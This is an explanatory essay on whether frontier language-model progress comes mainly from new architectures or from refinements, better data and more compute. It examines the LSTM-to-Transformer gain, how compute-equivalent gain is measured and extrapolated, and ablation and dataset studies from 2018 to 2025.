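# New architectures versus incremental improvement as drivers of frontier AI progress

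## What counts as an architectural change, and how gains are measured

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that training tunes until the network predicts text well. Developers have improved these models by using more computing power for training, assembling better data, improving the training procedure and, occasionally, changing the network's design, or architecture. The architecture determines which layers the network has, how they connect, and how information moves between positions in a text. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the Transformer, an architecture in which each position in a text draws directly on other positions through an operation called attention. It displaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time, and most leading language models since then have been Transformers of some kind.

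People in the field disagree about how much frontier progress comes from rare redesigns like that one and how much from patient refinement. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he would bet that a still-undiscovered architecture will be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took the remark as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scale alone. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, by contrast, credits the progress to big and little improvements in a hundred different directions. Skarupke writes that the source code of a modern open model still looks much like the 2017 design, a stack of attention blocks, matrix multiplications and normalization layers, but that almost every detail has changed.

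A common view is that large labs make the leaps by introducing new architectures, while smaller developers refine what is already known. This view combines a claim about which changes produce leaps with a claim about who makes them, and either could be true without the other. Testing them requires first defining what counts as an architectural change and deciding how to measure gains.

### Four sources of progress

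Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the easiest source to define. Architecture is the design of the network. The training recipe covers the choices around that design, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text), the learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of those adjustments), and the split of compute between a larger model and more text. Data covers the training material and the work of filtering, mixing and generating it.

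One way to tell architecture from recipe is to check whether the finished network calculates differently. A new optimizer finds better values for the network's parameters but doesn't change the calculation, so it belongs to the recipe. A mixture of experts (MoE) changes the calculation, so it counts as architecture even if the rest of the Transformer stays the same. An ordinary "dense" Transformer uses all its parameters on every token (a word or fragment of a word), whereas an MoE layer consists of many sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

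Most new attention variants also count as architectural changes. Standard attention compares every position in a text with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, n². One form of sparse attention changes the routes information takes through the network by letting each position draw on only about √n others. This reduces the computation to about n√n, which for a text of 10,000 tokens is a hundredfold reduction in this step. FlashAttention reorganizes the standard attention calculation to run faster on the chip but leaves the network's design unchanged. It is best counted under compute, because it allows more training on the same hardware.

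Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. The network's design does not change, which suggests the method belongs to the recipe, but it also uses its own compute and needs a new kind of data, problems with answers that a program can check. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, put it among changes that efficiency figures do not really capture. A commenter objected that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, which is an efficiency gain by any ordinary standard, and added that the problem sets would be useless without the method. That last point seems right, so any split of the credit between recipe and data is partly a convention.

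Published estimates define these categories differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses "software progress" for everything except compute, so the term includes better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts the move from LSTM to Transformer as a change of "algorithm", along with a new optimizer or learning-rate schedule. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates data from a "model recipe" that includes architecture, the optimizer and much else. Readers therefore can't infer much about new architectures from a large figure for "algorithmic progress" without knowing what it includes.

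Under the finished-network test, many incremental improvements also count as architectural changes. Moving a normalization layer or encoding word positions in a new way qualifies, yet such changes typically save less than half the compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare such different changes by expressing each one's gain in terms of compute. If a new method reaches the old method's performance with a third of the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Earlier work mostly treated this gain as one number per method. Gundlach and colleagues made it a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

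The function follows from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its compute. Part of the error is irreducible, because text is never fully predictable. Suppose the rest falls as A·C^(−a) for the old method and as B·C^(−b) for the new one, and let D be the compute at which the new method draws level. Then B·D^(−b) = A·C^(−a), so D = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). Dividing C by D gives the gain:

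f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b)

The exponents a and b set how steeply each curve falls, and A and B set its height. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every compute budget C, and the improvement is scale-invariant. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the new curve is the old one shifted sideways. If b is larger than a, the curves diverge and the gain grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

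If a/b = 0.7, the exponent on C is 0.3, so each tenfold rise in compute roughly doubles the gain (10^0.3 ≈ 2). The table compares this case with a parallel shift. Both methods start from an invented fivefold gain at 10^18 FLOP.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Gain, parallel shift | Gain, a/b = 0.7 | Compute the steeper method needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 5 | 5 | 2 × 10^17 |
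| 10^21 | 5 | 40 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| 10^24 | 5 | 320 | 3.1 × 10^21 |

The ratio is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, a ratio of 0.72, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale in roughly this way. Such small exponents also explain why researchers care about slight drops in error. At an exponent of 0.093, doubling the compute removes only about 6% of the reducible error, so a technique that removes 6% without extra compute is as useful as doubling the compute.

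At 10^15 FLOP, the steeper method in the table performs worse than the method it later beats by a factor of hundreds. A team that could run only small experiments would have good reason to drop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this early disadvantage in small models trained at two sizes. The techniques it had classed as "compute-dependent" hurt performance at the smaller size and matched the baseline at the larger. This is consistent with the idea that a method can lose at small scale and win at large scale, but it doesn't establish it, because the techniques did not beat the baseline and the experiment covered only two sizes.

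Extrapolation is the method's weak point. If a/b were 0.6 instead of 0.7, each tenfold rise in compute would multiply the gain by 2.5 instead of 2. Over six steps, the gain would grow about 250-fold rather than 64-fold. A modest error in the two fitted slopes is enough to cause this difference. Many estimates avoid the problem by assuming a parallel shift. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a line to relate capability to the logarithm of compute, and its main estimate assumes that progress raises the line without tilting it. According to an appendix, a tilt is possible, but detecting one would take models trained at widely different scales.

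Even for a well-known architecture like mixture of experts, estimates differ widely on the size of the gain and disagree on whether it grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant gain of at most 2x. Sanderson and colleagues estimate about 7x and class the gain as compute-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies, one finding a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the advantage over a dense model keeps growing with compute. Given these results, a constant 2x gain now looks too low.

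A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by its gain, which is the amount of compute the older method would have needed for the same result. In the table, a developer who uses the steeper method and goes from 2.5 × 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP raises actual compute about 125-fold and effective compute a thousandfold. The remaining factor of 8 would show up in the statistics as algorithmic progress, even though nobody invented anything new.

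The size of a measured gain depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large MoE Transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows exponentially from one model to the next, while the gain over dense Transformers stays constant at an assumed factor of two.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also distorts the measure. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold efficiency gain, but only because the teacher's own training compute isn't counted. Distillation reproduces an existing level of ability with less compute, but it does not let a developer at the frontier go higher with the same compute.

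Some improvements barely show up as efficiency gains. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by making large amounts of compute usable. As networks and computer clusters grow, training runs become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the work has gone into raising the scale at which this happens. A change that keeps a run at 10^25 FLOP from failing may show no gain in a test at 10^19 FLOP, where those problems don't occur.

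### Two senses of "step-change"

An innovation can be a step-change because it saves far more compute than usual. Most refinements give a compute gain of less than 2x, so a gain of 20x or 50x stands out. An innovation can also be a step-change because it lets models do something earlier ones could not. These two effects often occur separately. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, made models far more useful without making pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) more efficient. A lab can also use a large efficiency gain only to release a cheaper model with no new abilities.

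Scale blurs the first sense, since the same method can be a refinement at one budget and a leap at another. The second sense has a different problem, which is that steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability on a single benchmark. On a test where every problem takes 20 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer, a model that errs on 20% of steps solves about 1% of the problems. Halving the error rate to 10% raises the score to 12%, halving it again to 5% raises it to 36%, and at 2.5% it reaches 60%. The improvement per step was regular, but someone who looked only at the first and last scores would report a breakthrough. A jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a new architecture, or of any single innovation.

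### Who does the work

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models with close to the largest compute budgets. Smaller developers also build general-purpose models, but with far less training compute. "Smaller" refers to their budgets, not their skill, and the group includes the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models have come close to the frontier.

There is a decent argument for expecting these two groups to find different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have developed methods that favor large scale because it was scaling up. Developers with a fixed budget might instead learn to make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent methods can look modest in small tests, which makes them hard to recognize without a large budget. But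 this argument applies to any scale-dependent method, which could be a training recipe rather than a new architecture.

The two-way split also leaves out companies that investors fund to replace current methods. They belong to a wider class of research-first start-ups known as "neolabs". According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, Tworek founded the company to develop new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than Transformers. He had left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying that this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible there. By August, Core Automation was seeking up to $500 million, as Axios (2026) reported from a securities filing. In Paris, Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises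 $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It aims to build technology that handles the physical world better than products like ChatGPT do.

Some of this money funds work that is not architectural in the strict sense. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company with a couple of dozen staff and no product, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). It wants to build models that learn from far less data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* lists ideas for doing this, including new loss functions (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all current training. Both would be changes to the training recipe, even if radical ones.

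These start-ups don't fit the common picture well. They have little compute by frontier standards, yet they are the ones relying entirely on a leap. Tworek's reason for leaving suggests that a large lab may be a poor place for such work, although a founder who is raising money has a strong incentive to say so. Altman hopes for a new architecture but still calls betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. A lab with OpenAI's budget can fund both approaches.

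## From LSTM to Transformer: an advantage that grew with scale

The move from LSTMs to Transformers, which Altman uses as his benchmark for a future breakthrough, may be the largest single source of efficiency gains in language modelling since 2012. Estimates of the gain range from about sevenfold to several hundredfold. Much of the disagreement is about scale, because the Transformer's advantage appears to grow as developers use more compute.

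### How each network processes a text

An LSTM takes in one token at a time and carries forward a state, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the next token. Learned components called gates set how much of the old state survives. For each number c in the memory part of the state, the update is

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

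Here g_t is new content computed from the current token and the previous state. The gates f_t and i_t take values between 0 and 1. When f_t stays near 1 and i_t near 0, a stored number stays almost unchanged over many steps. This lets an LSTM hold information longer than simpler recurrent networks can.

Still, the state is the same size after 10,000 tokens as after 10, so new information has to displace old. The steps must also run in order because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, each state depends on the one before. The same is true of the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. Extra processors therefore do little to speed up training on a single text, and training time grows in proportion to the text's length. Developers can train on many texts in parallel, but memory limits how many long ones fit.

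Attention keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every position instead of one running state. From each vector the network computes three others, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, which gives one score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values, using these weights. For all positions at once, the calculation is

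Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Long vectors tend to produce large scores, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one position, which slows learning. Dividing by √d_k counteracts this. In a language model a mask also blocks later positions, so that the network can't simply copy the token it has to predict. Because a weighted average ignores word order, the network adds a code for each position to its input.

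Within a Transformer layer, the output at one position doesn't depend on the output at any other. The whole text is available during training, so a chip can process all positions at the same time in a few large matrix multiplications. A trained model still generates new text one token at a time.

Attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. In an LSTM, information from the first token goes through 499 updates before it reaches the 500th, and any of them can degrade it. Attention connects the two tokens in one step. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared both designs on the same data, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. One would expect that pattern from a model with a fixed-size state.

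Attention's drawback is that its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. For n tokens and vectors of length d, one attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations and one recurrent layer n·d². With vectors of length 512, a 100-token sentence takes about 5 million operations with attention and 26 million with recurrence. At 5,000 tokens, attention takes about ten times as many operations as recurrence.

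### A small experiment at a large company

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built translation models without any recurrence. Other researchers were already trying to avoid step-by-step computation by using convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions in parallel. Attention already existed as an addition to recurrent networks, but relying on it alone was new.

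"Attention Is All You Need" reported small experiments, run on one machine with eight GPUs. Training took 12 hours and 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the base model, and three and a half days and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the larger one. In English-to-German translation, the larger model beat every earlier system by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score for closeness to human translations. In English-to-French it scored 41.8, compared with 41.3 for the best earlier system, an ensemble of several models that used about 50 times as much compute.

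A large company made the leap, but many university groups could have afforded the hardware needed for the decisive runs, so this case supports only half of the common picture. That comparison covers only the final runs, not the earlier trials, and the paper's note on contributions credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants".

### An estimated 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the combined effect of this and every other improvement in pretraining. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective by a constant percentage each year. Under this model, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate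 from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues, who set out to explain this gain, give its starting year as 2012.

Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. None of the gains in their data reached even 10,000×, and they warned that some innovations might yield little at small scale. They estimated that physical compute had grown about a million-fold over the same years, so compute still accounted for more of the progress than algorithms did.

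Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2× for the Transformer alone (interval 3.3× to 45.7×). This estimate assumes that using a Transformer lowers the reducible error by the same proportion at every scale, so it could hardly detect an advantage that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60× estimate to the same paper. That number appears to be the 61× gain on a translation task that Hernandez and Brown measured in 2020, which Ho and colleagues cite as an example.

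### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues found that everything they tested in small models, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. They therefore checked whether some gains grow with compute.

They trained three kinds of network on the same web text. The "modern" Transformer used the standard current components, while the "retro" Transformer reverted four of them to approximate a 2017 design. The single-layer LSTM followed a strong recipe from just before Transformers became dominant. The Transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all tiny by current standards. Training texts were 128 tokens long, and each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter. Because a badly chosen learning rate can ruin a comparison, the team tried eight rates at each of 11 network widths and fitted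 a separate rule for the best rate for each design.

The scaling laws are power laws fitted to the lowest error that each design reached at each level of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOP, after subtracting an irreducible error of 1.9. The remaining error was 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute. The retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, close to the modern one's, so the steeper slope came mostly with the Transformer itself and not with later refinements.

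The compute gap therefore widens as the target error falls. At a reducible error of 3.4, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At 2.5, it needs 29 times as much. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77×. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's budget for 2023, the extrapolated gain from LSTM to early Transformer is 352×.

A better split of compute between model size and data contributes a further 3.7× gain, and smaller refinements contribute 2.6×, including an assumed 2× for mixture of experts. Together with the 352× gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers, these multiply to about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, the study measures each one's share by its logarithm, so the move to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total (log 352 / log 3,360).

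At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, algorithmic progress over the whole decade comes to perhaps 20×. Google published the Transformer openly, so any developer could use it, but by these figures it helped those with large budgets far more.

Much of the commentary quotes an earlier version of the study, which had different fits and a later end point. Epoch AI gives gains of 6.3× and 26× within the experiments and more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP. Forethought gives 91× for 2017 and a total of 21,400× for 2025. MIT FutureTech, the lab where most of the authors work, attributes 91% of the gains at the 2025 frontier to the two scale-dependent changes in its announcement. In the current version, which stops at 2023, the share is 88%.

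### Progress depends on the baseline

Yearly rates of progress depend heavily on the baseline. If compute grows at its historical rate of about 4.1× a year, the efficiency of the series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues consider rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to a dense Transformer.

The exact zero depends on the doubtful assumption that mixture of experts gives a constant gain. Even so, a developer who already uses Transformers can't infer how much further improvement to expect from a fast historical rate measured against LSTMs.

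An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case of scale dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. In such a world, better algorithms would eventually stop helping if compute stopped growing. The real world is less extreme. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the scaling study, Gundlach estimated algorithmic progress at around 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed.

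### How well the result holds up

According to the same appendix, Gundlach and colleagues showed "conclusively" that past progress favored large scales. That claim is too strong. Their largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The LSTM curve is therefore based on roughly one order of magnitude of compute, and the 2023 figure extends it by five more. Epoch AI called the similar step in the first version "heroically extrapolating".

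Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction to see how much mistakes in the estimated slopes could change the total gain. When they kept the error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first procedure is the fairer test because the second also changes the curve where the experiments had measured it. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case, so the finding that they dominated is much better supported than any particular multiplier.

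A separate doubt is that the extrapolation compares a Transformer that gains layers as it grows with an LSTM that keeps one layer at any size. There is good evidence that the single-layer baseline was fair at small sizes. The team also trained two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse at every size tested and improved less steeply as they grew. They also removed dropout, a standard LSTM setting, after finding that it hurt performance.

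The LSTMs were also smaller than their parameter counts suggest. In the largest, 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters are in the table that assigns 384 numbers to each of 50,257 vocabulary entries. The recurrent layer has only about 1.2 million, which is a weak basis for forecasting how huge LSTMs would perform. Training also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have hurt the LSTM. However, the short texts put the Transformer at a disadvantage, since they gave it little chance to use distant context. Gundlach and colleagues accept that more thorough tuning might reveal better scaling for LSTMs.

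Speech recognition offers some independent support, though the effect is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, with LSTMs ahead at small sizes. With those exponents, the Transformer's gain grows about sixfold over five orders of magnitude of compute, compared with about 25-fold using the exponents from the language experiments.

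Recurrent networks can scale well, however. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose layers can process a text in parallel during training. Across 672 training runs, with budgets from about 3 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, xLSTM reached lower error than a dense Transformer for the same compute. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and they didn't compare it with mixture-of-experts models. Even so, the result suggests that the large gap is specific to the classic LSTM and doesn't apply to recurrent networks in general.

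Counting operations also leaves out the Transformer's most practical benefit, which is that it makes fuller use of modern chips. An LSTM that needs 29 times the FLOP may therefore take far more than 29 times as long. Ho and colleagues similarly note that their estimate may understate the Transformer's importance if the architecture also made large amounts of compute easier to use.

The 22,000× target is also uncertain. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that Ho and colleagues treat all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. Developers' algorithms actually differ, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, their models will perform surprisingly well for the data used. The fit will then underestimate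 the benefit of extra data and attribute the improvement to the passage of time, which inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress.

There is a hint of this in the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so Whitfill calculated that the rate might be about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate this way would shrink it from 22,000× to about 3×. That is less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, so the full correction is probably too large. The bias could even run the other way, if developers with the best algorithms also use the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

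Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, conceded that this was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". It also weakens one argument for the scaling study, which is that it came within a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' total. That agreement confirms little if the total could itself be wrong by much more.

### Another way of sorting the advances

Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed dividing advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They put the Transformer (a gain of 20–50×), mixture of experts (7–11×) and sparse attention (4.8–7×) in the first group. They put rotary position encoding, a newer way of marking token positions, and layer normalization in the second, each with a gain of about 1.7×. As in the scaling study, the largest gains came from advances that need scale.

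Their figure for the Transformer comes from the translation results of 2017, not from new experiments, and the rivals they chose were ensembles. Against the best single models in the same results, the Transformer used only five or six times less compute, though it also translated better. Three quite different comparisons thus lie behind the estimates:

| Source | Transformer's gain | Basis of the comparison |
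|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2× (3.3–45.7×) | Published results for many architectures, with a nearly constant gain assumed |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20–50× | Ensembles of translation models from before the Transformer |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9× and 29× at two error levels; 352× extrapolated to 2023 | One-layer LSTMs trained for the study |

The distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances is less clear than those labels imply. When Sanderson and colleagues combined three supposedly compute-independent techniques, they measured a gain of 3.5× in a model with about 50 million parameters but only 1.8× in one with about 110 million. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, but the gain was not constant across them. They also suggested that compute-dependent advances all alter attention, though they acknowledged that this pattern may be a coincidence.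 Mixture of experts doesn't fit the pattern, since it normally replaces a different part of the network.

### Whether future progress needs a new architecture

Gundlach and colleagues infer from the Transformer's 72% share that future progress may depend on "discovering fundamentally new architectures rather than incremental refinements of existing ones". Byrnes's revised essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a similar account of past progress, with gains from the Transformer and perhaps another tenfold from changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018. The essay draws largely on the same study, so it adds little independent support.

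The inference has some support. If most refinements save less than half the compute, and their combined effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects, a very large gain must come from something else. But the period contains only one architectural change of this size, and a single case can't show how often such changes occur or whether another is available. The second-largest item, the new split between model size and data, was a change of training recipe, so large scale-dependent gains don't require a new architecture.

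The study's experiments also left out much of recent progress. It did not test better data, and it excluded reinforcement learning and reasoning models, although it cites an estimate that the first reasoning models were equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Its breakdown therefore can't show that these sources of progress are exhausted.

The 72% also depends on the choice of baseline, because it is a share of progress since the LSTM. A developer who trains Transformers already has that gain. If progress is measured from an early Transformer instead, the same accounting gives a gain of roughly tenfold by 2023. More than half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from dividing compute differently between model size and data.

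## Small refinements and better data, 2018 to 2025

In small models, refinements to the Transformer since 2018 have brought modest savings, and better training data has brought larger ones. This pattern is much less certain at the frontier.

### What the main refinements do

Rotary position encoding replaces the position codes that the 2017 design added to its input. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position m is rotated by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, their dot product depends on position only through (m − n)θ, so the attention score reflects how far apart the two tokens are, wherever they appear in the text.

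Normalization keeps the numbers in a deep network within a stable range. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from each vector and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which takes less computation. Developers also moved the normalization step. The original Transformer normalized after adding each block's output to its input, whereas modern ones normalize only what enters the block ("pre-norm"). This leaves an unbroken path from the first layer to the last.

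SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. The older version multiplies a vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a curve called GELU, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU adds a third matrix, so that one intermediate vector acts as a gate on another:

SwiGLU(x) = W₂ · (swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and swish is a smooth curve that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and suppresses large negative ones.

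The optimizer stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the error. Adam also tracks the typical size of each parameter's gradient and divides by it, so parameters with small gradients still move at a useful speed. AdamW, a close variant, became the standard. Most learning-rate schedules raise the rate during the first steps and then lower it, often along a cosine curve.

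### Parts that work as a package

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of these refinements by ablation. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time and retuned the learning rate. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. That loss is equivalent to guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens, so these were very weak models.

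| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of the original position codes | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization, both before the block | 1.09× |
| One common learning-rate schedule instead of another | under 1.05× |

The table understates the practical importance of some of these changes. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128, and large training runs need big batches to keep many chips busy. They also expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on text length, and the texts they used were short.

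Multiplying the separate gains overestimates the total. When the team reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together, the measured difference was 1.33×, while the product of the separate estimates was 3.55×. With the move from LSTMs included, the measured gain was 7.9× and the product was 21.7×. Both products are too high by a factor of about 2.7, and this excess arises among the four refinements.

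The overlap between refinements in this experiment can't be explained by some of them solving the same problem. If two refinements in a modern network did so, removing either one would do little harm because the other would still work. Multiplying their separate gains would then give a total smaller than their combined gain, which is the opposite of the observed pattern.

Gundlach and colleagues offer a better explanation by comparing the old components to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. An invented example with two components shows how this inflates the estimates. Suppose the old pair has an efficiency of 1, the new pair 1.33, and either mixed pair 0.7. Reverting either component alone lowers efficiency by a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the two factors gives an estimated combined gain of 3.6×, but replacing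 both old components gains only 1.33×.

The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The 1.33× joint gain comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the single-component gains come from individual training runs. Using individual runs throughout gives a joint gain of 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×. The fitted curves also differ slightly in slope, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. If that difference is real, the modern package's advantage grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute and would double over seven orders of magnitude.

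### Recipes crossed with corpora

Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, chose one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of recipe and corpus.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains documents that a classifier selected from far larger web scrapes as likely to improve a model. Patel and Han used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and searched for the best model size at each. They used the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the same context length of 2,048 tokens throughout.

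Prediction error is a poor measure for comparing models trained on different texts, so the comparison used scores on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, better data from 2019 to 2025 gave a compute gain of 12.0×, and better model recipes gave 3.7×.

They also trained every recipe on every corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula in which each score is the sum of an average, a recipe effect and a data effect. The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% comes from interactions and noise, which are hard to separate with only one run per combination. Broadly, a better recipe raised scores by about the same number of points on old data as on new data.

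The compute gains combine less neatly than the scores. Patel and Han's joint estimate for changing both recipe and corpus compounds to about 15× over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for the recipe gives about 44×. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, better data contributes 12× when counted first but only about 4× when counted after the recipe. Data contributes more than the recipe in either case, but the margin depends on the order.

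Patel and Han argue that model research mattered even before reasoning models, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. They compare the models of 2019 to sailboats and later ones to container ships, which may be no faster but can carry far more without capsizing.

They also suspect that careful data selection helps less as models grow, because poor documents crowd out useful ones mainly in small models, which have little capacity. For a large model, strict filtering may also leave so little text that developers must repeat it dozens of times. In that case a larger corpus of lower average quality works better.

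Corpus size could push the result the other way. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A frontier run needs trillions of tokens. The growth of corpora since 2019 is therefore essential to large models but barely affects this comparison. Most of Patel and Han's corpora are selections from the same public archive of web pages, so their comparison also leaves out synthetic and expert-written data.

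The choice of benchmark also affects how datasets rank. The Pile, a corpus with many medical papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. OLMES questions are in ordinary English, so such breadth does little to raise scores, and a coding test might rank the two differently. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of data has a smaller effect in larger runs. In a 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

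### How far the argument for data goes

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had proposed almost the same experiment and strongly expected the datasets to explain most of the progress. Millidge argues that forecasters should treat data as a third source of progress alongside compute and algorithms, because gains from better training data are usually labelled "algorithmic progress" and credited to methods.

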